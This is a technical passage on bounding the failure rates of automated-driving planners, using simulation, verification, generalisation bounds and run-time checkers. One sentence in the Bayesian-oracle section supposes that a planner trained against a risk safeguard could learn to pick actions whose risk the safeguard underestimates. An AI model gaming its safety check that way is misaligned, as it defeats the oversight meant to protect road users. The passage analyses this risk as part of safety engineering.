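Suppose the lane change in the importance-sampling example can also fail because a motorcyclist, hidden behind the approaching car, pulls out to overtake it. This has a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁷, which raises the true failure probability to 10⁻⁶. If the developer hasn't thought of motorcyclists and leaves them at their natural frequency, 300 runs will almost certainly not include this case. The estimate will still be about 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the true value, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.8 to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. A few thousand more runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

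Importance sampling is still correct on average here, but almost every study would give an estimate that is far too low. The motorcyclist would appear in about one study in 3,700 and could then push that study's estimate above one in a hundred. If the simulator contains no motorcyclists at all, the average is wrong too.

Feng and colleagues ran into a similar problem. In one version of their training, the sampler learned from data it had generated itself. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. They solved this by collecting the training data with a separate sampler that never changed.

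They also compared their accelerated results with 234 million plain runs. This is an unusually thorough check, but at the measured rate those runs would have contained only about 37 crashes, give or take six by chance. The accelerated results could therefore have missed a type of crash responsible for a tenth of the total without the comparison revealing it.

Liu and colleagues' method may also have blind spots. It measures danger by what would happen to a human driver, so it may miss situations that people handle easily but the automated car does not. It also makes only one vehicle at a time more dangerous, so failures in which two drivers make a mistake at the same moment remain relatively rare. The method still includes some ordinary behaviour to limit the effect of these blind spots.

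The best safeguard is to run many plain simulations as well. If 30 million of them contain no failure of a type that the sampler missed, all such types together have a probability below 10⁻⁷ with 95 per cent confidence. These extra runs use up much of the computing time that the sampler saves, but they are practical in a fast simulator.

### Situation grids

A situation grid lists the combinations of conditions that a vehicle can meet, so that testers can see which ones they have left out. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a vehicle that patrols a warehouse. The grid's 16 situations combine four yes-or-no factors: whether the vehicle is passing through a door, and whether an obstacle, a person or another robot is nearby.

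Testing gives the probability that the vehicle will move from each situation to any other, or fail, in the next step. With nothing nearby, for example, the vehicle has an 85 per cent chance of staying in that situation, a 5 per cent chance of meeting another robot and a 1 per cent chance of failing. A program called a probabilistic model checker combines these probabilities to calculate the risk over several steps. The probability of failing in fewer than ten steps was 20 per cent from the empty situation and 44 per cent when another robot was present. Surprisingly, it was lowest, at 11 per cent, when an obstacle, a person and a robot were all present, so these numbers are best read as an illustration of the method.

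The calculation shows how risk builds up as one situation leads to another, which separate failure rates for each situation would not show. But Proma and colleagues drop any situation that does not occur in testing. In their example, this removes all four situations in which the vehicle passes through a door with an obstacle in its path. They acknowledge that rare, dangerous situations can be lost this way. A failure bound would be safer if it kept unobserved situations and treated each as a certain failure until there are data on it.

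A grid for motorway lane changes would need many more factors. Each yes-or-no factor doubles the size of the grid, so twenty of them give about a million situations. Counting tests can't replace the grid, because many tests may cover the same situation. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios of which only 4 were really different, because the other 48 varied only in objects that were irrelevant to the car's driving.

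### From the simulator to the road

Even a perfect estimate of the simulated failure probability can be wrong about the road. Let R(x) be the probability of scenario x on the road and S(x) its probability in the simulator, where a scenario includes everything that happens, including the automated car's own movements. The two failure probabilities then differ by

p_road − p_sim = Σ f(x) × [R(x) − S(x)].

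This difference is largest if the car fails in exactly those scenarios that are more common on the road than in the simulator. The sum then equals the total variation distance between R and S, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of scenarios. Hence

p_road ≤ p_sim + TV(R, S).

To claim a bound of 10⁻⁷, a developer would therefore need a simulator whose total variation distance from real traffic is below 10⁻⁷. If the simulator leaves out a single situation that occurs once in 10,000 lane changes, the distance is at least 10⁻⁴, so the bound is at least 1,000 times the target no matter how many simulations the developer runs.

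He et al. prove that the real failure rate is at most the simulated estimate plus three errors, which come from the limited number of runs, the model of the vehicle and the model of its surroundings. Importance sampling and subset simulation reduce only the first of these errors. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁷, the other two are likely to be much larger.

Current simulators fall far short of this accuracy. Liu and colleagues model human error by letting each simulated driver occasionally overlook a neighbouring vehicle, and they adjust how often this happens until the crashes resemble recorded ones. Their simulated human drivers crash 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan's records. The rates agree partly because of this adjustment, and an accurate crash rate for human drivers does not guarantee an accurate one for an automated car, which may fail in different situations.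 They also gave the Autoware driving software the true positions of all objects, so the result excludes perception errors.

Feng and colleagues modelled only vehicles and road layouts, so their crash rates don't account for rainy nights. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) finds that existing simulations of dangerous events are biased in how drivers behave, how vehicles move and how often each kind of event occurs. It uses records of real crashes to make simulated crashes more realistic.

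The total variation bound assumes the worst case about which scenarios cause failures, so a developer who can justify further assumptions can get a tighter bound. If no scenario is more than twice as common on the road as in the simulator, the real failure probability is at most twice the simulated one, so a simulated value of 5 × 10⁻⁸ would be enough to bound the real one at 10⁻⁷. This condition is far more useful, but it does not hold if the simulator leaves out even one kind of failure that occurs on the road.

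He and colleagues suggest reducing the problem another way, by proving the vehicle safe in as many scenarios as possible and simulating only the rest. If the unproved scenarios make up one lane change in 1,000, both on the road and in the simulator, the distance between the two distributions within that group only has to be below 10⁻⁴. That limit is still demanding, but it is a thousand times looser than the one that applies when every lane change is simulated.

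### Pairing real and simulated tests

A few real tests can help correct a simulator. The developer recreates each of n real lane changes in the simulator, with the same starting positions and speeds, and also runs many additional simulations. The corrected estimate is

average of all the additional simulations + average of (real result − simulated result) over the n pairs.

This removes the simulator's average error for the kinds of lane change in the sample. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) cites a similar method, Sim2Val, which uses the correlation between test platforms to make estimates more precise. With unlimited simulation and the best weighting of the simulated results, a correlation of ρ reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times that of the real tests alone. For a common quantity, such as the average braking forced on the driver behind, a correlation of 0.9 would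 cut the number of real tests needed by about four fifths.

When failures are very rare, pairing simulated with real lane changes does not reduce the number of real ones needed. If no simulated or real lane change fails in 1,000 pairs, the correction is zero and the estimate is the simulator's own. With 95 per cent confidence, those pairs show only that the simulator misses a real failure in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 lane changes. Lowering that limit to one in ten million would take 30 million pairs, and that many real lane changes without a failure would support the bound without a simulator.

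Another approach is to drive a real car on a test track among virtual vehicles, as in the last two rows of the table above. Using real steering, brakes and tyres removes most of the error in the vehicle model, but the traffic is still simulated. The small number of tests is also a weakness. A type of crash that occurs in fewer than one in 50 accelerated tests could easily be absent from 156 of them, and its weight might be large enough to change the result.

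Liu and colleagues repeated some of their Autoware tests on a track in this way and saw a similar variety of crashes. They also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 against a dummy car and a dummy child on moving platforms. It passed all ten tests. If the tests had been random encounters of one kind, they would support an upper bound of 26 per cent on the probability of failure per encounter, at 95 per cent confidence.

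## Why learned planners are hard to bound

Driving records and simulation work the same way for a learned planner as for any other, because they only count how its manoeuvres end. But engineers can also read a hand-written rule, prove it correct, or show that an update left it unchanged, whereas a neural network's rules are stored in millions of numbers that nobody can read in this way. Researchers have tried to bound the failures of such networks by proving properties of the network, by bounding how well its training carries over to new situations, and by having a model estimate the risk of each decision. None of these methods has yet produced a bound close to one failure in ten million for a planner that works from camera images.

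### From camera images to a path

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) describes the main designs for learned planners. UniAD and VAD, two early end-to-end planners, combine perception, prediction and planning in one network, using a shared bird's-eye view of the road. Hydra-MDP and SparseDriveV2 score a fixed list of candidate paths and pick the best. SimLingo and Orion use a language model to interpret the scene before choosing a path.

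The driver-assistance model openpilot, which *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts for city driving, plans in two steps. A network with 353 million parameters turns recent camera frames into lists of numbers, and a second network, with 16 million parameters, turns those lists into eight positions for the car over the next four seconds. Neither network contains an explicit rule that the gap behind the car must exceed 42 metres, so if the car keeps to such a limit, it does so because its training examples did.

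Most learned planners begin by imitating recorded human drivers. A small steering error puts the car in a position that the recordings rarely contain, where it makes larger errors. Open-loop tests don't detect this because they compare single plans with a recorded drive. In a closed-loop test, the car continues from its own mistakes, so only closed-loop results correspond to a failure rate per manoeuvre.

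### Failure rates on the 2026 benchmarks

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested seven learned planners on 269 junction turns in three simulators built from real driving recordings. A turn counted as failed only if the planner was at fault, for example by leaving the road, stalling or missing the turn.

Bench2Drive, the most widely used closed-loop benchmark, has 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of traffic situation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) defines the benchmark's success rate as the share of routes completed without any infraction. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests three learned models on the benchmark, alone and then with added driving skills and a safety filter. *AgentMoT* (2026) reports merging separately, and those results are the closest to a motorway lane change.

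| Test | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Turns, AlpaSim simulator (human driver: 0%) | 24% | 96% |
| Turns, HUGSIM simulator (human driver: 12%) | 32% | 58% |
| Turns, Odyssey simulator (human driver: 11%) | 44% | 91% |
| 433 AlpaSim scenes, at-fault collision or leaving the road | 7% | 55% |
| Bench2Drive routes, learned model alone | 25% | 34% |
| Bench2Drive routes, with added skills and safety filter | 7% | 14% |
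| Bench2Drive merging, no added skills | 30% | 40% |

Even the lowest of these rates is about 700,000 times the target for the lane change. The benchmarks concentrate on difficult situations and mostly test research models, so a commercial fleet on ordinary roads fails far less often, as Waymo's crash record shows. The benchmarks are also far too small to show that a planner meets the target. Completing all 220 routes without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that a planner fails on fewer than 1.4 per cent of such routes.

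A planner's score can also depend on code outside the network. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's standard controller sometimes replaces a planner's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. When they switched this off, UniAD's success rate on ten routes fell from 30 per cent to zero, while VAD's stayed at 30 per cent. A failure bound therefore has to be stated for the whole system, including the code that carries out the plan.

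*LaWanle* shows that a small change in heading can make a planner fail a turn it normally completes. Rotating the car by four degrees at the junction entry made three planners fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 such turns, each of them only when the rotation was in one particular direction. Moving the car sideways by five centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. A situation-specific bound has to assume that similar situations carry similar risk, and a planner this sensitive to its heading gives little support for that assumption.

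Second, results did not transfer between simulators. Five of the planners had a "home" benchmark, on which their developers had trained them or reported results. These planners completed an average of 64 per cent of turns on their home benchmark and 36 per cent on the other two. A developer who bounded the average failure rate using only the home benchmark would have badly underestimated the rate on the others.

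### What a network verifier proves

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a given set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the claim as

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds,

where f is the network, X the set of inputs and ψ the property.

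Suppose a small network uses three numbers to decide whether to change lanes: the gap behind, the car's own speed and the speed of the approaching car. In the motorway example, with the car at 90 km/h and the approaching car at 130 km/h, the smallest acceptable gap is about 42 metres. X could contain every gap from 0 to 42 metres at those speeds, and ψ could be the condition that the network scores "stay" above "change lanes". Each test would check only one gap, but a proof would cover every gap in X, including untested ones such as 41.37 metres.

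Most verifiers use bound propagation. They start with the range of each input and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain each later value. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let the first layer compute

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂.

y₁ and y₂ both lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, simple interval arithmetic puts the sum between −4 and 4. But the sum is 2x₁, which can only lie between −2 and 2. The method overestimates the range because it ignores that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs. In a deep network, these overestimates compound until the range is too wide to be useful.

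Better methods keep a linear formula in the original inputs instead of just a range, so x₂ cancels out. They still need approximations wherever the network is not linear, such as at a unit that outputs zero for negative values and passes positive ones through. If the final range is too wide to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem, for example into gaps of 0 to 21 and 21 to 42 metres, and calculates tighter ranges for each half. This splitting, called branch-and-bound, continues until the verifier has proved every part or found a counterexample (*Closing the Loop*, 2026). The number of parts can grow exponentially, because the problem is NP-complete even for networks with the simplest common units.

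The networks in the annual verification competition give an idea of what current tools can verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 13,000 parameters and five inputs, and an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The classifier's tasks are only to check whether small changes to one particular image can alter its classification, so they don't show that a driving network of similar size could be verified. Transformers, the type of network in openpilot's planning stage, are harder to verify. The competition's two vision transformers have only two and three layers and classify about 60 per cent of test images correctly. Their tasks allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range, which is too little to see.

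A proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but the car's computer rounds. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for counterexamples so close to the limit that rounding determines whether they count. A developer can guard against rounding errors by proving the property with a small margin.

### "Safe path" as a property of pixels

The three-number network was easy to specify because the safety condition is a formula in gap and speed. A camera-based planner receives millions of pixel values, and no formula picks out the images that show a car 60 metres behind at 130 km/h. The developer could take one image recorded on a dry afternoon and allow every pixel to vary slightly. The resulting set would include copies of that image with faint noise, but not images of the same car on a rainy night, when nearly every pixel is different.

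Verifiers usually get round this by replacing the camera with a second network that generates images. In one of the competition's tasks, the generator produces images of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels from the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier joins the generator to a network that estimates distance from the image, then checks that the estimate stays close to the input distance. The combined network has only five inputs, so the property is again a simple formula.

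*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) extends the idea to a vehicle in motion. It counts a system as safe only if no trajectory reaches an unsafe state under any lighting or weather in the model. Loose calculations can make this worst-case guarantee impossible to prove. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) found that a wide range of vehicle positions produces a wide range of images, which leads to loose limits on the controller's possible actions. Its method therefore splits the positions most finely where they affect the action most.

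Such a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces spray from a lorry's wheels, the proof does not cover spray. The developer therefore has to measure how often real images fall outside the generator's range. Simulation is limited in the same way, because its model also differs from the real road. Verification is more promising for a learned planner that receives a list of objects with their positions and speeds, as in older modular systems, but the errors in that list then need their own bound.

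### Bounding generalisation

A network usually fails less often on its training data than on new data, because training selected it to do well on the training data. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") corrects for this. The developer chooses a probability distribution P over networks before seeing the data, and training produces a new distribution Q. For each manoeuvre, the car draws a network at random from Q.

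Let r̂ be the failure rate of these networks in n independent training environments and r their true failure rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every Q at once:

kl(r̂ ‖ r) ≤ [KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n / δ)] / n

The left side measures how far apart the two failure rates are. KL(Q ‖ P), the complexity term, measures how far training moved the distribution from its starting point, in units called nats. If no training run fails, the inequality implies

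r ≤ [KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n / δ)] / n.

With a complexity term of 1,000 nats and δ = 0.05, the logarithm adds only about 15. A bound of 10⁻⁷ therefore requires

n ≈ 1,015 / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 10 billion

independent lane changes without a failure. A thousand cars driving without pause would need more than fifty years to make them.

A complexity term of 1,000 nats is also optimistic. The final training in *Lao Siji* took one hour on a single graphics processor and moved the trained weights by only 3.9 per cent. Suppose P is centred on the 16.2 million weights before this training, Q is centred on their values afterwards, and both add random noise a tenth as large as a typical weight. The complexity term is then about 1.2 million nats. Reducing it to 1,000 would require noise 3.5 times as large as a typical weight, which would almost certainly ruin the network.

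PAC-Bayes bounds have nevertheless been useful in robotics. In *PAC-Bayes Control* (2021), Majumdar, Farid and Sonar trained policies to minimise the bound directly and obtained guarantees for unseen environments. Their examples included simulated obstacle avoidance and grasping, as well as a small drone flying between obstacles. These guarantees are for failure rates measured in per cent. With a thousand environments, the bound cannot fall below about 0.7 per cent, even if no run fails and the complexity term is zero.

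Newer methods avoid the complexity term by freezing the network and running it in fresh environments. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues use these test runs, or rollouts, to bound the performance of robots trained by imitation. They aim for the tightest bound from few runs. The zero-failure rule applies directly to the fresh data because they were not used to choose the network.

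| Method | Failure-free lane changes needed for 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|
| Rollouts of one frozen network | 30 million |
| Rollouts of 20 networks, best one chosen afterwards | 60 million |
| PAC-Bayes, 1,000 nats | 10 billion |
| PAC-Bayes, 1.2 million nats | 12 trillion |

The second row matters in practice because developers usually compare versions on the same test. *Lao Siji* states that its training recipe, driving rules and submitted network were chosen using the same 433 scenes on which it reports most results. A developer who counts the versions tried can correct for this kind of selection by adding a small term, which for a choice among 20 networks is ln 20, or about 3 nats.

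For a target of 10⁻⁷, rollouts are clearly the better choice. PAC-Bayes lets a developer use the same data for training and for the bound, which helps when data are scarce, but at this target it needs several hundred times more data than rollouts do. However, evidence from rollouts applies only to one frozen network.

### Asking a model for the risk of each decision

Verification and generalisation bounds provide little information about the lane change the car is currently evaluating. For AI systems in general, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes bounding the probability of harm separately for each action and rejecting any action whose bound is too high.

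The system keeps many theories of how the world works and gives each a posterior probability, which rises when the theory predicts new observations well. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the system uses the one that makes the most cautious prediction among those still plausible. The table gives an invented example with ten theories of how the driver behind will react, seven of which the data have nearly ruled out.

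| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted risk of this lane change |
|---|---|---|
| The driver makes room | 90% | 10⁻⁹ |
| The driver holds speed | 9% | 10⁻⁸ |
| The driver accelerates to close the gap | 1% | 10⁻³ |

Averaging over the theories gives a risk of about 10⁻⁵. This is too low if the third theory is true, so the cautious bound is 10⁻³ and the car stays behind the lorry.

The main theorem defines "plausible" with a threshold α. Ranked from most to least probable, a theory stays in the set if it holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. If

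α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk predicted by any theory in the set is at least the true risk, for every action at every time. A single δ covers the whole life of the system, so the developer doesn't have to divide it among millions of decisions. The observations also don't have to be independent.

If ten theories start out equally likely and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.005, which keeps the aggressive-driver theory in the set. Raising α to 0.05 would remove that theory and reduce the bound to 10⁻⁸, but the guarantee would then hold with only about 50 per cent confidence.

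Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler version for independent observations from a fixed distribution. After some finite number of observations, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm gives a valid bound. The theorem doesn't give this number, so a developer cannot tell whether the car has made enough observations.

Both versions require the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior probability above zero. Ten theories of one driver are easy to list, but a theory of all motorway traffic would be enormous. If specifying it took 1,000 nats, its prior would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and α would have to be smaller still. Almost any theory that predicts danger would then remain plausible unless the data had made it extremely improbable, so the car would hardly ever change lanes.

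Theories that assign a high probability of failure are slow to rule out by observing failures alone. To make a theory with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ a thousand times less plausible than one with 10⁻⁷, the car must complete almost eight million lane changes without a failure. The method can rule out such theories faster only if they also differ in what they predict about common events, such as how hard drivers usually brake when someone changes lanes in front of them.

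Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simple game. For up to 25 rounds, an agent chose among ten actions whose average rewards were unknown, and an explosion ended the game if a reward exceeded a limit. With α close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. The agent died often when α was close to 1, because the safeguard rejected few actions. At that setting, the risk estimate was usually too low for actions with a true risk of one half. The game had at most 1,024 theories, so the computer could update all of them exactly.

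This overcaution is the first of six open problems they list. Calculating the posterior probabilities and finding the most cautious theory must both be fast enough to do before every action. Complete theories may be too large to handle, and turning an ordinary-language description of harm into a probability is unsolved. The last problem is the most serious for a failure bound, because a neural network would have to approximate these calculations and its errors could make the bound too low. A planner trained against the safeguard might even learn to find actions whose risk the safeguard underestimates.

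### Confidence in unfamiliar scenes

One way to estimate risk with less computation is to train several networks on different parts of the data and measure how much they disagree. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a car at junctions without traffic lights. Each network predicts a range of outcomes for an action, and the method compares their predictions for the worst cases. Strong disagreement suggests that the training data contained few similar situations, and a safety filter then corrects the planner's action more strictly.

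This is a sensible use of disagreement, because the disagreement only has to indicate when the filter should be more careful. A failure bound, however, needs the reported probability to be correct, and there is little reason to trust that probability in unfamiliar scenes. Li and colleagues warn that a learned policy can be overconfident in such scenes if it doesn't estimate its uncertainty, and say that their own policy has no formal guarantee without the filter. In the experiments by Marques and colleagues, both models without calibration missed most of the unsafe paths. Networks trained on the same recordings can also agree on a wrong prediction. If none of the recordings contains a motorcyclist pulling out from behind a car, all the networks may confidently predict an empty lane.

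Checking the failure probabilities a planner reports takes as much testing as bounding the planner itself. If a planner reports a risk of 10⁻⁷ for its easiest lane changes, a developer needs 30 million of those lane changes without a failure to confirm it. Confirming the figure on dry days does not show whether it is right in road spray.

### Retraining

A new version of the network invalidates the old rollouts unless the developer can bound how much its behaviour changed. The size of the change in the weights is a poor measure of this. In *Lao Siji*, a new navigation input and a 3.9 per cent change in the trained weights reduced failed scenes from 247 to about 35 out of 433. A change of the same size could presumably increase failures by as much.

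Fixing a known weakness does not always improve driving either. *LaWanle* trained a planner to recover after being pushed off its line at a junction. The planner then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without the new data. But it completed no more ordinary turns on any of the three benchmarks, so testing only the repaired fault would have overstated how much its driving had improved.

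Comparing the two versions' choices is more informative. If they choose different paths in at most a share η of lane changes, then

p_new ≤ p_old + η.

A developer can estimate η without new driving by running the new network on stored camera recordings of old lane changes. If the network chooses the same path as before throughout a recording, the old outcome still applies. If the paths match in all of 30 million recordings, η is below 10⁻⁷ at 95 per cent confidence. Tiny differences in the path are acceptable if the safety condition has enough margin to allow for them.

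A useful update, however, changes some decisions. Suppose the new version acts differently in 1 per cent of lane changes. To keep their contribution to the failure probability per lane change below 10⁻⁷, it must fail in fewer than one in 100,000 of them, and showing this takes about 300,000 failure-free examples. This greatly reduces testing if the developer can recreate the changed situations deliberately, but finding 300,000 of them in ordinary traffic would again take 30 million lane changes.

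Proof could replace some of this testing. Verifiers can sometimes prove that two networks' outputs differ by no more than a given amount for every input in a set. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies the splitting method described above to such comparisons. For camera images, the developer would again have to define the set of inputs. The method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also limits each change, but it needs a first policy that already meets the target.

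Failure data for a planner may stop being valid even if its network is frozen. In *ROSE-Drive*, the network's weights never change, but AI coding agents study the driving records and rewrite the skills around it. Each revision produces a new system, so failures counted before the revision apply only to the previous system.

### The same mistake in every car

Cars with the same network tend to fail together at a confusing junction, whereas human drivers make different mistakes, so the junction misleads only some of them. For a fleet of 10,000 cars that drive continuously and make 22 lane changes an hour each, the target rate allows about 190 failures a year. If new road markings on one slip road mislead the network every time and 500 of the cars pass in a day, the fleet has 500 failures that day, which is more than two years' allowance.

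The average bound could still have been correct for the traffic in which the developer measured it. But an authority concerned about many failures in one place also needs a limit on those, and a way to withdraw the manoeuvre quickly. Sharing a network also has advantages, because a failure in one car reveals a fault in all of them, and one good update can fix it everywhere.

Shared errors also weaken redundancy. Two independent planners that each fail once in 3,000 lane changes fail together about once in nine million, but two copies of one network fail together about once in 3,000. Even different networks may share errors if they learned from the same data. *AgentMoT* can plan in three ways, using different combinations of its internal networks. Each way completed 40 per cent of the Bench2Drive routes that test giving way, and so did a version that chose among the three for every plan, so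 all three almost certainly failed on the same routes. On five routes where the car had to yield to an emergency vehicle, adding a check that used both front and rear cameras raised the average driving score from 70 to 100, so the system had needed more information there rather than another planner.

### When bounding the checker is enough

Engineers who favour run-time checkers reply that nobody needs to bound the network. The checker rejects unsafe paths whatever produced them, and it is simple enough to prove correct. If the planner proposes an unsafe path in a share u of lane changes and the checker accepts a share m of those, then

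P(failure) ≤ u × m + P(checker rejects the path and the fallback fails).

If nothing is known about the network, u could be 1, so m has to be below 10⁻⁷. If u is 7 per cent, the lowest failure rate in the benchmarks above, m can be as high as 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, before any allowance for the fallback. The bound therefore depends mostly on the checker, and retraining the network affects it much less, provided that the new version does not propose unsafe paths that the checker is worse at recognising.

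Simple safeguards already prevent many failures, though none of those in these benchmarks comes with such a proof. The *Lao Siji* system limits its speed with a hand-written rule for following the vehicle ahead. Without that limit, the number of failed scenes rose from 35 to 103, mostly because the car ran into vehicles in front. But the rule relies on the network's estimate of where the vehicle ahead is, so an error in that estimate can cause both the planner and the safeguard to fail. Even with the rule, about 15 of the 433 scenes ended in a front collision.

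*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds a layer that adjusts the VAD planner's paths and checks them for collisions. This reduced collisions from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre over 220 routes. On a set of 36 routes, removing the collision check raised collisions from 10 to 17. Removing the part that rewards progress cut collisions to 2, but the car completed only 15 routes instead of 22. A strict safeguard around a weak planner can reduce collisions by leaving the car stuck.

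A checker can guard against a learned planner's errors when the safety condition is a formula, the checker's measurements come from sensors and software that don't share the network's errors, and a safe alternative is always available. A motorway lane change nearly meets these conditions before the car leaves its lane. Its safety depends on gaps and speeds, a rear radar can measure these separately from the cameras, and the car can stay where it is. Halfway across, the alternative is less reliable because returning to the old lane also requires a gap. The approach fails for manoeuvres whose safety depends on recognising what something is. For example, a checker that uses only positions and speeds would let the car drive past a stopped school bus.

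## Combining the evidence into one bound

A checker with a complete proof protects a lane change only while the proof's assumptions hold. A developer can bound the probability of failure by listing every way the assumptions can fail, bounding the probability of each and adding up the bounds. Each bound can rest on whichever method suits it best, such as proof, calibration, road data or simulation. The hard part is showing that the list is complete and that backup systems don't fail together.

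### Splitting the failure probability

Suppose a proof shows that the lane change is safe if the vehicle is inside its operational design domain, perception errors and other drivers' behaviour stay within stated limits, and the checker and hardware work. A failure then requires at least one of these conditions to be false, so

P(failure) ≤ P(outside the domain, undetected) + P(perception error beyond its limit) + P(others outside their limits) + P(checker or hardware fault).

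The probability of failure per manoeuvre is at most the sum of the probabilities of the problems that could cause it. This is the union bound, so it holds even if one storm causes several of these problems at once. The illustrative values below add up to the target.

| Source of failure | Limit | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain, undetected | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Road data and staged tests of the domain monitor |
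| Perception error beyond its limit | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | Calibration against independent recordings, redundant sensors |
| Others outside their limits | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | Drone or roadside recordings, simulation |
| Checker or hardware fault | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Machine-checked proof, component failure rates |
| Sum | **10⁻⁷** | |

The limits have to be safe in combination. In the motorway example, the measured gap is 60 metres. The smallest acceptable gap is 42 metres if the driver behind reacts within one second, or 47 metres if the reaction takes 1.5 seconds. A developer might let the radar overstate the gap by up to 18 metres, which is safe with a one-second reaction, and separately allow reactions of up to 1.5 seconds, which is safe if the measurement is exact. But if the true gap is 45 metres and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, both limits hold and the lane change still fails. None of the four terms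 covers this case. To allow reactions of 1.5 seconds, the developer has to reduce the radar limit to 13 metres.

Splitting the claim into terms does not by itself reduce testing, because each term has a smaller limit than the whole. Under the zero-failure rule, 30 million lane changes support the whole target of 10⁻⁷ at 95 per cent confidence, but a single term with a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ needs 150 million. A term needs less testing only if the developer can prove its limit, reuse old data for it or express it as a product of larger probabilities.

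Suppose one lane change in 10,000 starts outside the domain and the monitor misses one in 5,000 of these. The domain term is then 2 × 10⁻⁸. The developer could support these figures with 30,000 ordinary lane changes, all inside the domain, and 15,000 tests outside it, all detected by the monitor. Engineers can stage the tests, for instance by driving into heavy snow, but the tests have to resemble the ways cars leave the domain by accident.

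The term for other drivers can also be a product. If they exceed their limits in one lane change in 100,000, and three in 1,000 of these violations lead to a failure, the term is 3 × 10⁻⁸.

Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, expect hardware error rates of around 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸. If the higher figure is a rate per hour, the probability that a fault begins during a six-second lane change is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. But a fault can stay hidden until the next self-test. With a test every ten minutes, the average probability that a hidden fault is present is about 0.8 × 10⁻⁸, which leaves 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ for faults in the checker.

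Ciuffo and colleagues warn about simply adding up residual risks, and their warning applies here because the sum is valid only if all four terms refer to the same mix of lane changes. If half of all excessive perception errors happen on rainy nights, and such nights are five times as common in winter, a perception term of 3 × 10⁻⁸ for the year becomes about 9 × 10⁻⁸ in winter. The total then exceeds the target even if the other terms stay the same.

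### Adding up the doubts

Each limit can also be wrong because of unlucky data. If each of the four holds with 95 per cent confidence, the shortfalls of 5 per cent add up, leaving only 80 per cent confidence in the sum. For 95 per cent overall, each limit needs 98.75 per cent. This is practical because the amount of failure-free data needed grows only with ln(1/δ), where δ is the shortfall, so each limit needs 46 per cent more data. But every measured factor in a product counts as a separate limit, and eight limits at 95 per cent each would leave only 60 per cent confidence overall.

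Lavaei, Di Lillo and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Estimation of Collision Risks for Autonomous Vehicles*, prove this rule for groups of vehicles. If vehicle i has a collision risk of at most pᵢ with confidence 1 − δᵢ, then

Suppose each vehicle i, for i = 1, …, M, has a collision probability of at most pᵢ, and this bound holds with confidence of at least 1 − δᵢ. Then P(any vehicle collides) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M, with confidence of at least 1 − (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_M).

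A barrier certificate bounds each vehicle's collision risk. It is a function of the vehicle's state that is small where the vehicle starts, large wherever it collides, and on average hardly grows from one time step to the next. Because the value is unlikely to grow from small to large, the vehicle is unlikely to collide. Fitting the function to sampled movements avoids the need for the vehicle's equations of motion.

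Lavaei and colleagues use a simulated platoon of 100 vehicles as their case study, with each vehicle keeping its distance from the one ahead. With 244,993 samples per vehicle, each certificate holds with 99.98 per cent confidence. The shortfall of 0.02 per cent per vehicle adds up to 2 per cent across the platoon, so they report a collision risk of at most 1 per cent over 100 time steps, with 98 per cent confidence.

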